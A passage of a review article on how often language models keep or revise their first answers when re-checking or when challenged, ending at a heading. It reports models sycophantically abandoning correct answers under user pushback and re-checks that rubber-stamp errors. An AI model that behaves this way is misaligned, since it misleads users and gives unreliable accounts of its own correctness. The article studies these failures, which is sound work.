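# How often AI models confirm their own first answers

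## What it means for a model to confirm its first answer

A model confirms its first answer when it checks that answer and then keeps it or calls it correct. Users and developers commonly ask a model to check its answer because a wrong answer often reads as fluently as a right one. Many newer systems also check their work without being asked.

Researchers disagree about how often models confirm their first answers. Some think models do so over 90% of the time, while others think models give up good answers at the first sign of doubt. Researchers also disagree about why models confirm wrong answers. Some think models judge errors more leniently when the errors are their own, and others think models miss errors because they would make the same ones again. These views are hard to compare because studies that seem to measure the same rate have often counted different things.

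### One exchange, five outcomes

Suppose a user asks a model, "How many days after 3 March is 3 May?" and the model answers 60. The right answer is 61, because 3 April is 31 days after 3 March and 3 May is 30 days after that. The user then writes, "Please check that." The model may reply that 60 is correct, or it may recount and get 61, or miscount and get 62.

A model's *first answer* is the first complete answer, solution or verdict it gives to a task, before any check. A *reassessment* is any later step in which the model judges or rates that answer, or has the chance to revise it. Revision by the model alone, without tests, tools or outside feedback, is called *intrinsic self-correction*.

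A right first answer can end in two ways and a wrong one in three:

- right kept (61 stays 61)
- right lost (61 becomes 60)
- wrong kept (60 stays 60)
- wrong corrected (60 becomes 61)
- wrong changed to another wrong answer (60 becomes 62)

Most published tables have only four rows. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labels them confident, unconfident, critical and stubborn. The "stubborn" row holds every case in which the first and final answers are both wrong, whether the model kept its answer or switched to a different wrong one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) also combines these two cases. When Mistral Large revised its answers to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, 81.5% of all the questions went from wrong to wrong. That figure doesn't show how many of its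 wrong answers the model kept. Yes/no questions don't have this problem because they have only one wrong answer.

### The arithmetic of a confirmation rate

The *confirmation rate* is the share of all first answers, right and wrong together, that the model keeps or endorses. Write p for the accuracy of the first answers, kR for the share of right answers kept and kW for the share of wrong answers kept. Then the confirmation rate C is

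C = p·kR + (1 − p)·kW

When the model is free to revise, kW is its *wrong-answer retention*. Its *right-answer loss* is the share of right answers that it changes to wrong ones. This equals 1 − kR if each question has a single right answer.

Two invented models, each facing 1,000 questions, show what the total can hide.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First-answer accuracy (p) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
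| Share of right answers kept (kR) | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Share of wrong answers kept (kW) | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Right answers kept | 784 of 800 | 380 of 400 |
| Wrong answers kept | 140 of 200 | 528 of 600 |
| Confirmation rate (C) | 92.4% | 90.8% |

Models A and B both confirm their first answers about nine times in ten, and their rates differ by less than two points. But 15% of the answers A confirms are wrong (140 errors), compared with 58% for B (528 errors). A reader therefore can't tell from the confirmation rate alone which model to trust.

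Real data show the same pattern. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) reports how answers changed on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages. Llama-3.1-70B stayed right on 2,762 of the 2,921 questions it first answered correctly, and stayed wrong on 227 of the 349 it first answered incorrectly. If we ignore any unreadable replies, which Zhang scores as wrong, the model confirmed 91% of its first answers, including 95% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones.

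Yang and colleagues derive a similar identity for accuracy after revision, which equals Acc1·CL + (1 − Acc1)·CS. Acc1 is first-answer accuracy, CL is the share of right answers that stay right, and CS is the share of wrong answers that become right. CL is equivalent to kR, but CS gives only an upper limit for kW, 1 − CS, because the model may change a wrong answer to another wrong answer. For GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their figures (Acc1 = 93.6%, CL = 96.8%, CS = 23.9%) imply a confirmation rate between 90.6% and 95.5%.

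Accuracy is also a poor guide to confirmation because gains and losses cancel out. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 131 of 200 answers right before the question "Are you sure?" and 132 after it. The model corrected ten wrong answers and replaced nine right ones with wrong ones, so at least 19 answers changed while the score rose by one.

Whether corrections outweigh losses also depends on how accurate the model's first answers were. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the break-even point as c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers corrected and k is the share of right answers lost. A second look raises accuracy only when first-answer accuracy is below that point. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and lost only 5.4% of its right ones, which put its break-even point at about 87%. Its first-answer accuracy was 89%, so the second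 look lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

### Six ways of asking

A reassessment can take several forms, and each yields a different number.

- *Unprompted re-checking.* Many models write out their working before the final answer, in a *reasoning trace*, and phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me check again" can mark a re-check there. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) covers 1,132 responses of this kind from a model that answers questions about audio. A second model identified the answer that the first had settled on just before the phrase. Afterwards 24% of the wrong answers had become right and 8% of the right ones had become wrong. The count depends on the second model's reading, and it omits traces with no settled answer to compare.

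- *A neutral second question.* Yang and colleagues simply ask the question again. Other "neutral" requests lean towards keeping: Zhang's includes the words "Don't change the answer unless contradicted by the question". *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) uses a prompt that leans the other way, telling the model to choose what it believes "even if it differs from the previous selection". The resulting score, the proportion of original selections that the model maintains, is a confirmation rate under another name.

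- *A correct/incorrect verdict.* Here the model judges and doesn't revise. A verdict of "correct" on a wrong answer is a *false acceptance*, and its rate is a share of wrong answers only. The wording of the question matters even without any pressure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of the two, but the models' rates of "yes" departed from that pattern by up to 6.6 percentage points.

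- *A numerical rating.* Someone has to decide which score counts as approval, or how large a movement counts as a change. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta of nine models working as graders, a mild expression of doubt at once reversed 14.0% of two-way verdicts but only 0.5% of ratings on a five-point scale, where a change meant a move of at least two points.

- *A challenge.* "Are you sure?" casts doubt on the answer without offering a reason. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a separate prompt from "Think again" and "You are wrong", sensibly, since the last of these asserts an error. Some challenges also name a rival answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that naming one raised the share of replies that matched it by 14 to 50 points.

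- *A verdict in a fresh context.* The model receives the question and the answer in a new conversation that does not contain the exchange in which it produced the answer. A check in the original conversation mixes two influences, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out: the instruction to reconsider, and the history that the model still has in view. (Experiments that hide the first answer while leaving the rest of the conversation in place pull these apart in another way.)

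Details that seem technical can matter as much as the form of the question. Lee gave Qwen3-4B the same challenge on the same questions and changed only the maximum length of the reply. The model corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers with a limit of 96 tokens (word pieces) and 43.2% with a limit of 1,024. A scoring rule can also make answers appear stable. Zhang's records for OLMo-3-7B on GSM8K show 533 right answers both before and after the check, with none gained or lost. The model explicitly chose to keep its answer 869 times, and the scoring rule kept the answer by default in another 432 cases.

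### How many answers would have changed anyway

Language models usually pick each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same question can get different answers. Some answers would therefore change if the model were asked the question again without seeing its first answer or being told to check it.

If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 20%, two independent attempts will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model with no memory of its first attempt would therefore appear to confirm 68% of its answers to this question. The rate depends on whether the first answer was right, because a fresh attempt matches a correct answer 80% of the time but a wrong one only 20% of the time. If the same model keeps 70% of its wrong answers when asked to check them, seeing the earlier answer probably made it more likely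 to repeat it. If it keeps 20%, the check may have done no more than a second independent attempt would.

Huang and Zhang tested models on 240 short moral scenarios against a baseline they call a memoryless redraw, in which the model answers again independently of its earlier answer. They placed in the transcript a verdict that the model gave in only a minority of its attempts. Without any pushback, models switched from that verdict about 53% as often as the baseline predicts when it appeared alone, and 37 to 40% as often when a rationale came with it. Models were therefore more likely to give a verdict if it was already in the transcript. The scenarios have no agreed answers, so the result measures how stable verdicts are, not whether they are correct.

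Huang and Zhang also ran a matched control for a different purpose, to isolate the effect of a user's pushback. The control used the same transcript, including the earlier answer, with only the user's line of pushback deleted. They subtracted the rate of changed answers in the control because models can change answers without pushback. On longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers in the control, and a raw count would have wrongly attributed all of those changes to the user.

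No single correction works for all models. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports ten identical runs of a survey task, scored for agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. On one set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 0.97, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60. *Jagged Judges* provides a usable floor for grading tasks. Depending on the model, 2% to 9% of verdicts changed when the task was repeated, a string of random characters was added to the instructions, or the order of two arguments was swapped.

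Researchers often try to remove the randomness by having the model always take its most likely next word. But Gupta and colleagues note that a model that changes its first answer in 20% of samples will still keep it in its single most likely reply, so the experiment will record a rate of zero for such changes. They drew 20 replies to each question instead. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) similarly tests first answers by asking each question ten times, and treats the model as sure only if nine or ten replies agree.

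A model can be confident in a wrong answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) follows 81 trivia answers from Qwen2.5-7B that were wrong at first and still wrong after one follow-up. Asking the original question again in a fresh chat corrected none of them. If a model would give the same wrong answer every time, its baseline retention is 100%, so keeping that answer is not evidence of attachment to it.

Deciding whether a model confirmed its first answer requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Comparing whole texts doesn't work because they almost never match exactly. In *Ask Again* (2026), which repeatedly put identical queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, at most 0.062% of pairs were word-for-word repeats. Comparing only the final answers is better, but it can mistake a rewording for a correction. In *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese picture puzzles, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced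 one idiom about shelter from wind and rain with a near-identical one, and this counted as a correction. Without that case, the model's net gain from revision is zero.

Some tasks have no right answer, so kR and kW are undefined for them, but the confirmation rate can still be measured. In the word game Codenames, Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns, a confirmation rate of about 1%, and its score dropped.

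### When the second answer is only easier to read

Most benchmarks use software that searches a reply for its final answer, for example the number after a row of hash marks. If the reply reaches its length limit before the final answer, or copies the placeholder from the instructions unfilled, the software finds no answer and scores the reply as wrong. Asking the model to check its work gives it another chance to put an answer where the software looks, so the score can rise without the model revising an answer.

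Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how much of the apparent benefit of self-correction comes from this fault. They split the change in accuracy into three parts:

Δtotal = Δcontent + Δrecover + Δloss

Each part is a share of all the questions. Δcontent is the share that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong, counting only questions where the software could read both answers. Δrecover is the share where the first answer was unreadable and the second was readable and right. Δloss is negative and measures the share where a right first answer was followed by an unreadable second one. If both answers are unreadable, the question scores zero both times and doesn't affect the sum. The sum is exact because every question falls into one of these groups.

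On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose by 14.5 points after revision, of which 13.8 were recovery and 0.7 were content. The same fault can also make revision appear to lower accuracy. The smaller Qwen3.5-2B lost 5.3 points on the same test under prompts that tended to cut replies short, but gained 8.0 after Chen and colleagues repaired the prompts. Researchers could have published either result as a finding about the model's reasoning.

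A model whose first reply was unreadable may have changed its answer on the second attempt. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the model's original working fixed and forced it to finish with an answer in a permitted form. In the settings with many unreadable first answers, this closed a median 71% of the gap between the total change and the content part. On MMLU, the larger model's gain shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. Unreadable first answers therefore explain most of the gain there, but perhaps not all of it. The remainder may be real correction, or it may come from the forced ending, which is a small new question.

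Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra. Scores rose in all five tests, by up to 27.5 points, but the content part of the gain was zero each time. These results deserve less weight because between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, and the content figure covers only the readable ones. Models do sometimes make real revisions. On short trivia questions, Qwen3.5-4B gained 3 points from content, and the two smallest models changed 7% to 20% of their readable answers in five of six settings, mostly for the worse.

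An unreadable first answer counts as wrong, and a readable second one then counts as a correction, so wrong-answer retention looks lower than it is. A model that never reconsiders its answers could therefore appear to correct itself often. It is safest to compute kR and kW only where both answers are readable and to report the unreadable ones separately. Lee avoided text searches and read each answer from the probabilities that the model gave to the option letters. In pilot runs, software that searched the text for letters had often picked up options that the reply only mentioned.

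### Confirming an answer and preferring it

Confirmation is a model's yes-or-no judgement on a single answer of its own. It differs from *self-preference*, which is a judge model's tendency to favour its own output over other output of equal quality. A model that approves nearly every answer will confirm its own at a very high rate without favouring them. A harsh grader might reject most of its own answers and still rank them above all others.

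Testing whether ownership matters when a model checks a single answer requires comparing how often it accepts its own mistakes with how often it accepts other models' mistakes. Suppose a model accepts 70% of its own wrong answers. If it also accepts 70% of other models' wrong answers to comparable questions, it is lenient in general. If it accepts only 50% of theirs, the 20-point difference is its *own-error excess*. The excess alone doesn't show whether the model accepts its own mistakes because they are its own or because it would make them again.

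## The view that models almost always confirm

On this view, a model that checks its own answer uses extra computation but almost always reaches the same answer, because the text it writes after an answer restates or defends it. The idea goes back to experiments in which models reviewed their answers on request. The best evidence for it is newer and comes from reasoning traces, where models re-check their answers unprompted thousands of times.

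### The first measurements

By 2023 several research groups had reported that models could raise their scores by reviewing their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found a flaw in some of that work, which had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. Models therefore got another try only when they were wrong. Huang and colleagues tested models on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, without using the correct answers in this way. The models answered each question, then wrote a review of their answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

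| Accuracy (%) | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

GPT-3.5 kept 74.7% of its GSM8K answers through both rounds, which coincidentally equals its final accuracy. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. GPT-4 kept more of its answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

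These models are long out of date, and even then their results only partly supported the view. GPT-3.5 changed a quarter of its answers to school mathematics problems, and it changed so many on CommonSenseQA that its accuracy halved. The runs with the answer key also show the largest share of wrong answers it could have kept. The key prevented changes to right answers, so every gain came from a wrong answer the model corrected. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, so it corrected 35% of its wrong answers and kept at most 65%. On CommonSenseQA it kept at most 43%, although some of its corrections there were probably lucky guesses among the remaining options.

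### Counting answers inside a trace

The case for this view became much stronger when researchers began studying the checks that models make without being asked. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) collected reasoning traces from eight models, with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on problems from five mathematics benchmarks. The easiest was MATH500, where the best models score above 95%, and the hardest were the 2024 and 2025 papers of the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. Each model produced 3,427 traces, including 32 attempts at each of the 60 AIME problems.

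Kang and colleagues used another model, gpt-oss-120b, to find the answers inside each trace. They gave it the problem and the trace with numbered lines, and it marked every line that stated a candidate answer or came within one trivial step of it. For example, if the problem asks for the remainder when N is divided by 1,000, a line that gives N as 2016 contains the candidate answer 16. The model did not have to solve the problem. A rule-based program then marked each candidate right or wrong.

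Four people checked 426 extractions from 100 traces and judged 94% correct. Changing the extractor model or instructions made little difference to where the first candidate appeared. But the human check covered only the lines the extractor marked, so it could not show how many candidates the extractor missed. The extractor could easily miss a wrong answer that the model wrote down and immediately dropped, and each miss would make the model seem to change its answer less often than it did.

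Kang and colleagues treated the text between two successive candidate answers as one re-checking step and sorted the steps by what happened to the answer. In over 90% of steps the answer stayed the same, either right both times or wrong both times. Steps that turned a wrong answer into a right one usually made up less than 2% of the total. The pattern held for all eight models and five benchmarks.

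Depending on the model, text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, and it added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Kang and colleagues then trained a small model to detect the first candidate answer and stop Qwen3-8B there, which saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. When a second small model chose which problems would be allowed up to three candidates, the saving fell to 24.5% and the accuracy loss to 2.9 points.

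Other studies have found similar behaviour with different methods. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined the checks that two reasoning models made after they had answered mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ corrected none and made three correct answers wrong. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) searched more than a million traces from smaller models for places where the model switched from one approach to another. About 6.3% of traces contained a switch, and those traces were typically less accurate than the rest. The true share may be somewhat higher, because doubtful cases were counted as no change.

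Some evidence also suggests why a model would re-check an answer without really examining it. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers models gave immediately, without reasoning, with those they later reached by reasoning. Reasoning traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half of cases where the two answers differed more. In a second experiment, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had reasoned its way to a first answer. The reasoning after that point shrank by 31% to 53.5%, while accuracy fell by less than a point on two letter-counting tests and rose on three harder tests. Much of the re-checking therefore seems to happen because the reasoned answer conflicts with the model's immediate one, which the question keeps bringing back, and not because the model has found a fault in its reasoning.

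### Why traces with more re-checking make better training data

Models improve a lot when developers train them on long traces full of re-checks, which is odd if re-checks rarely fix anything. Kang and colleagues tested whether the trained models learn to correct themselves or just get better at the first attempt.

Kang and colleagues started with traces in which the correct answer came up more than six times, and cut each trace after its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to its sixth. The model that wrote each trace then completed the cut versions with a final answer. They trimmed the six resulting training sets to 28 million tokens each. Traces with more re-checking are longer, so the sixth set covered only 3,405 problems, compared with 6,754 in the first.

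Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both did better after training on the sets with more re-checking, even though these sets covered fewer problems. With traces written by Qwen3-8B, scores averaged 4.05 points higher after training on the sixth set than on the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of these points and later corrections for only 0.3, although the models used an extra 5,636 tokens per trace for re-checking. With traces written by DeepSeek-R1, the gain was split more evenly, with 2.65 points from better first answers and 1.15 from later corrections.

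Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for right answers, had a similar effect. It raised one 7-billion-parameter model's first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the contribution of re-checking by 0.1 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that a trace with many re-checks gives the model being trained several routes to the same answer, which is reasonable, but they did not test this separately.

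They also tried to teach correction directly. Five training sets used the same 6,000 or so problems, but the share of problems whose trace included a wrong-to-right step ranged from 0% to 100%. Adding more of these corrective traces didn't help. After a wrong candidate, Llama's next candidate was right 5.0% to 5.9% of the time, with no upward trend as the share grew. For Qwen, the range was 3.6% to 4.6%.

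These are the study's most direct figures on wrong answers, and they support the view. But they cover only one step at a time, in two small models that got most of the problems wrong. Small chances of correction also add up over several steps: if a model has a 5% chance of correcting a wrong answer at each step, and the steps are independent, it will have corrected about 23% of its wrong answers after five steps.

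### Removing the re-checks

If most re-checks change nothing, a model should do about as well without them. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on *self-affirmation reflections*, their term for re-checks that only confirm what the model has already written, which is usually correct. The first word of these re-checks, often "Wait", tends to have a lower probability than the first word of other re-checks, so the model could easily have moved on instead.

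Liu and colleagues therefore blocked "Wait" and "wait" whenever the model gave them a probability below a threshold. They changed nothing else, and the method needed no retraining. The table shows their main results, averaged over four mathematics tests.

| Model | Reduction in length | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18.7% | −0.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.3% | +0.7 |
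| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.1% | 0.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 9.1% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4% | −0.6 |

They also blocked the words during reinforcement learning that rewarded short answers. This training halved the length of the smallest model's output and raised its accuracy by 0.4 points. Without the blocking, the same training shortened the output by only 29% but raised accuracy by 1.8 points.

The headline results are slightly too favorable because Liu and colleagues tried five thresholds on each model and chose the one with the best balance on the same tests they reported. The averages also hide a difference between easy and hard problems. At the highest threshold, which blocks the most re-checks, all five models lost accuracy on AIME 2024, by 1.6 to 4.1 points. On MATH500, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.0. Each AIME score rests on only 240 answers, so the smaller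 losses could be noise, but all five scores fell. Some of the blocked re-checks would probably have helped on the hardest problems.

### How "over 90%" became a general rule

The figure of over 90% now circulates as part of a much stronger claim. In an essay on his website, *Why AI Systems Can’t Catch Their Own Mistakes*, Nova Spivack writes that models checking their own reasoning confirm their initial responses "over 90% of the time regardless of correctness". He cites Huang and colleagues, who report no such figure. The closest number in their paper is 74.7%, the share of GSM8K answers that GPT-3.5 kept. The figure probably comes from Kang and colleagues, whose work the essay describes separately and mostly accurately, but their finding does not support the stronger claim either.

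The models in that study re-checked their work without being asked, inside their traces and before giving a final answer. These re-checks are weak evidence of what happens when a user reads a finished answer and writes "Please check that."

Kang and colleagues were also counting steps, and a trace can contain many steps but only one first answer. Suppose a model writes 60, corrects it to 61 and then restates 61 six times. Six of its seven steps leave the answer unchanged, so it confirms 86% of the time by this count, even though it dropped its first answer at the first step. Even without restating, the share of steps that leave the answer unchanged can exceed the share of first answers that survive. If each step has a 90% chance of leaving the answer unchanged, and the steps are independent, only 66% of first answers will remain unchanged through four steps.

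The words "regardless of correctness" are the least justified part of the claim, because the figure, like the confirmation rate, pools right answers with wrong ones. An ideal checker would keep every right answer and fix every wrong one at the first re-check. If its first answers were as accurate as those of DeepSeek-R1-0528 (89.1%) and each trace had four steps, its answer would stay the same in 97% of steps. Even if only 60% of its first answers were right, the figure would be 90%. So a model could have a rate above 90% whether it catches all of its mistakes or none of them.

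The other figure, that under 2% of steps change a wrong answer to a right one, is more informative, but it also depends on how many wrong answers there were to fix. The ideal checker with DeepSeek's accuracy would make such a change in only 2.7% of steps.

Finally, the count gives extra weight to easy problems, because the models re-checked those more. Magistral-Small wrote an average of 9.3 candidate answers per trace on MATH500 and about 4 on the AIME papers. MATH500 made up 15% of the model's traces but roughly 28% of its steps, while the two AIME papers made up 56% of its traces and 37% of its steps. Repeated correct answers to easy problems therefore contribute a lot to the total of over 90%.

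### What happens to wrong first answers

The claim that models confirm their answers whether or not they are right needs a figure for wrong-answer retention. Kang and colleagues do not report one, and it cannot be recovered from their tables. They do give the accuracy of first and final answers for each model on each benchmark, which is enough to set a limit. Write A₁ for first-answer accuracy and A₂ for final accuracy. The rise from A₁ to A₂ equals corrections minus losses, so there must have been at least that many corrections:

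share of wrong first answers that ended right ≥ (A₂ − A₁) / (1 − A₁)

Qwen3-8B went from 92.2% to 97.4% on MATH500, so at least two-thirds of its wrong first answers ended right (5.2 of 7.8 points). On AIME 2025 it went from 67.9% to 70.8%, and the minimum is only 9%. The same calculation for all eight models gives these ranges:

| Benchmark | Wrong first answers that ended right (minimum) | Wrong-answer retention (maximum) |
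|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 29% to 67% | 33% to 71% |
| Olympiad Bench | 12% to 28% | 72% to 88% |
| AIME 2025 | 2% to 10% | 90% to 98% |

On the easiest benchmark, then, none of the eight models kept 90% of its wrong answers. On AIME 2025 they might have.

Some of the corrections in the MATH500 row may be artefacts, much like the unreadable first answers described earlier. If the extractor mistook an intermediate result for an answer, the model would appear to correct an error it had never made. About 6% of extractions were faulty in the human check, which matters because only 5% to 16% of first answers on MATH500 were wrong.

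The early-stopping experiment offers a partial check, because the model gave its own final answer there. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate, its error rate on MATH500 rose from 2.6% to 5.6%. Re-checking therefore seems to have cut errors by about half, unless the detector often stopped the model too soon.

There is better evidence for hard problems, and it supports the view. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first solution in a trace with the alternatives the model wrote later. They report that when the first solution was wrong, the later ones stayed wrong 75.4% to 82.8% of the time. Those percentages understate the result because they are shares of a total that also includes right solutions followed by wrong ones. Among only the cases that began with a wrong solution, 92% to 95% stayed wrong on AIME 2025, and 96% to 99% did on GPQA-Diamond,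 a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures include switches from one wrong answer to another, so they too are upper limits on how often the models kept their first answer.

The two studies roughly agree on how often Qwen3-8B corrected a wrong first answer on AIME 2025. It did so about 6% of the time in Jiang and colleagues' data and at least 9% of the time in Kang and colleagues'. The studies disagree about the net effect. Jiang and colleagues found that a wrong solution followed a right one almost three times as often as the reverse, whereas Kang and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 2.9 points. The most likely reason is that a model can write a worse alternative and still submit its first answer.

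A model that stays wrong on a hard problem may be unable to solve it, so its persistence doesn't show that it is confirming its first answer. Telling it that it failed may not help much either. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) had eight models write trick questions to a set of rules, told them which ones had failed and asked for replacements. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the replacements that failed did so in the same way as the original. The models had been told that the original questions failed, so these repeated mistakes were not a case of confirming a first answer.

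In mathematics, however, models can often fix errors that they leave uncorrected without intervention. Chen, Wu and colleagues took 62 wrong answers that DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct and cut each trace just after the wrong answer. They then told the model to look for the cause of any failure, consider what it could have done differently and adjust its strategy, and gave it examples of how to do this. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers. Evidently, they could have solved most of these problems, but their usual re-checks were not thorough enough.

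But telling a model to explain a failure comes close to telling it that it has failed, and the test included only wrong answers, so it could not show whether the same instructions would also overturn right ones. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro included right answers when they added a cue to reconsider and had their models try again. Accuracy on MATH500 still rose by 8.41 points, and they link the benefit to cases where the model was uncertain the first time.

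## The view that models abandon answers too easily

On this view, a model asked "Are you sure?" often apologizes and changes its answer, even when the first answer was right. Researchers usually treat this as a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The main evidence comes from experiments in which a scripted user questions every answer, right or wrong, so the user's doubt is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

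### The first challenge experiments

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five chat assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on questions from five datasets. After each answer, the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and then asked for a final answer. The assistants sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones, even when they had separately stated high confidence. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. An assistant could admit a mistake without changing its answer, and the study counted the two separately.

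Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, ran a larger test, the FlipFlop experiment, with 67,640 conversations across ten models and seven classification tasks. If a model's reply to the challenge left its answer unclear, the user asked for a final one. The paper reports that, on average, models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 points of accuracy. But those averages cover five different challenges, and the results depended heavily on the wording.

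| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 |
| Doubt from a user with a linguistics PhD | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 |
| "My teacher told me this answer is wrong. Are you sure?" | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

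Even these old models confirmed 73% of their first answers when asked only "Are you sure?", and changed the other 27%. Adding "I don't think so" doubled the share of answers they changed.

Every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so the changes were not random. Accuracy still fell, mainly because the models started with more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, but about 88% of its first answers were right, and its accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

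### Second answers that were worse than the first

In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) gave three models from 2024 a milder request, "Please think again carefully". In one task, the models judged whether each of 250 arguments was logically valid.

| Model | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | First accuracy | Second accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
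| GPT-4o | 12% | 30% | 62% | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 98% | 66% | 45% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 98% | 99% | 68% | 33% |

Mistral reversed nearly every verdict, so the accuracy of its second answers almost exactly equals the share of answers it first got wrong. This suggests that it treated the request as an instruction to switch. Randomness can't explain these changes, because Pawitan and Holmes kept it so low that repeated runs differed on only about 1% of questions.

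The models were more likely to change their first answers because they had given them without any explanation. When Pawitan and Holmes had the models work through a structured reasoning procedure first, GPT-4 Turbo changed 54% of its right answers and Mistral changed 55%. Those rates are still high, but well below the 83% and 98% seen without explanation.

### "Are you sure?" put to newer models

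The best recent figures on the effect of simply asking "Are you sure?" come from *Certainty robustness*, which asked models this after each of 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score barely changed, as described earlier, but GPT-5.2's score halved.

| Model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 (54%) | 6 of 67 (9%) | 133 → 67 |
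| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 (7%) | 10 of 69 (14%) | 131 → 132 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 (1%) | 7 of 31 (23%) | 169 → 174 |

GPT-5.2 confirmed at most 61% of its first answers, while Gemini 3 Pro confirmed between 84% and 96%. By Lee's break-even formula, the question would have helped GPT-5.2 only if fewer than about 14% of its first answers had been right. The view that models abandon answers too easily therefore describes GPT-5.2 well but is a poor description of the other two models.

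Small open models also tend to abandon right answers more often than they correct wrong ones when challenged. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested two models with four styles of pushback, including emotional appeals and claims of authority. The models switched from right answers to wrong ones 42% and 43% of the time, but from wrong answers to right ones only 12.5% and 14% of the time. Part of that gap arises because a model that changes a wrong answer can switch to another wrong one, whereas any change from a right answer is an error.

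The gap between how often models abandon right answers and how often they correct wrong ones seems to narrow as models grow. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) covers eight models from the Qwen and Llama families and reports that the first rate fell towards the second, matching it by 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers had predicted that the gap would persist at every size. However, GPT-5.2 abandoned right answers at six times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones, so a strong model can still have a large gap.

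These counts also depend on whether they include answers that a model withdraws without replacing. In the same study, Qwen-1.5B gave wrong answers less often under emotional pushback than under simple pushback. When withdrawn answers were counted along with wrong ones, the combined rate was higher under emotional pushback, although this second difference could be due to chance.

### Challenges that name another answer

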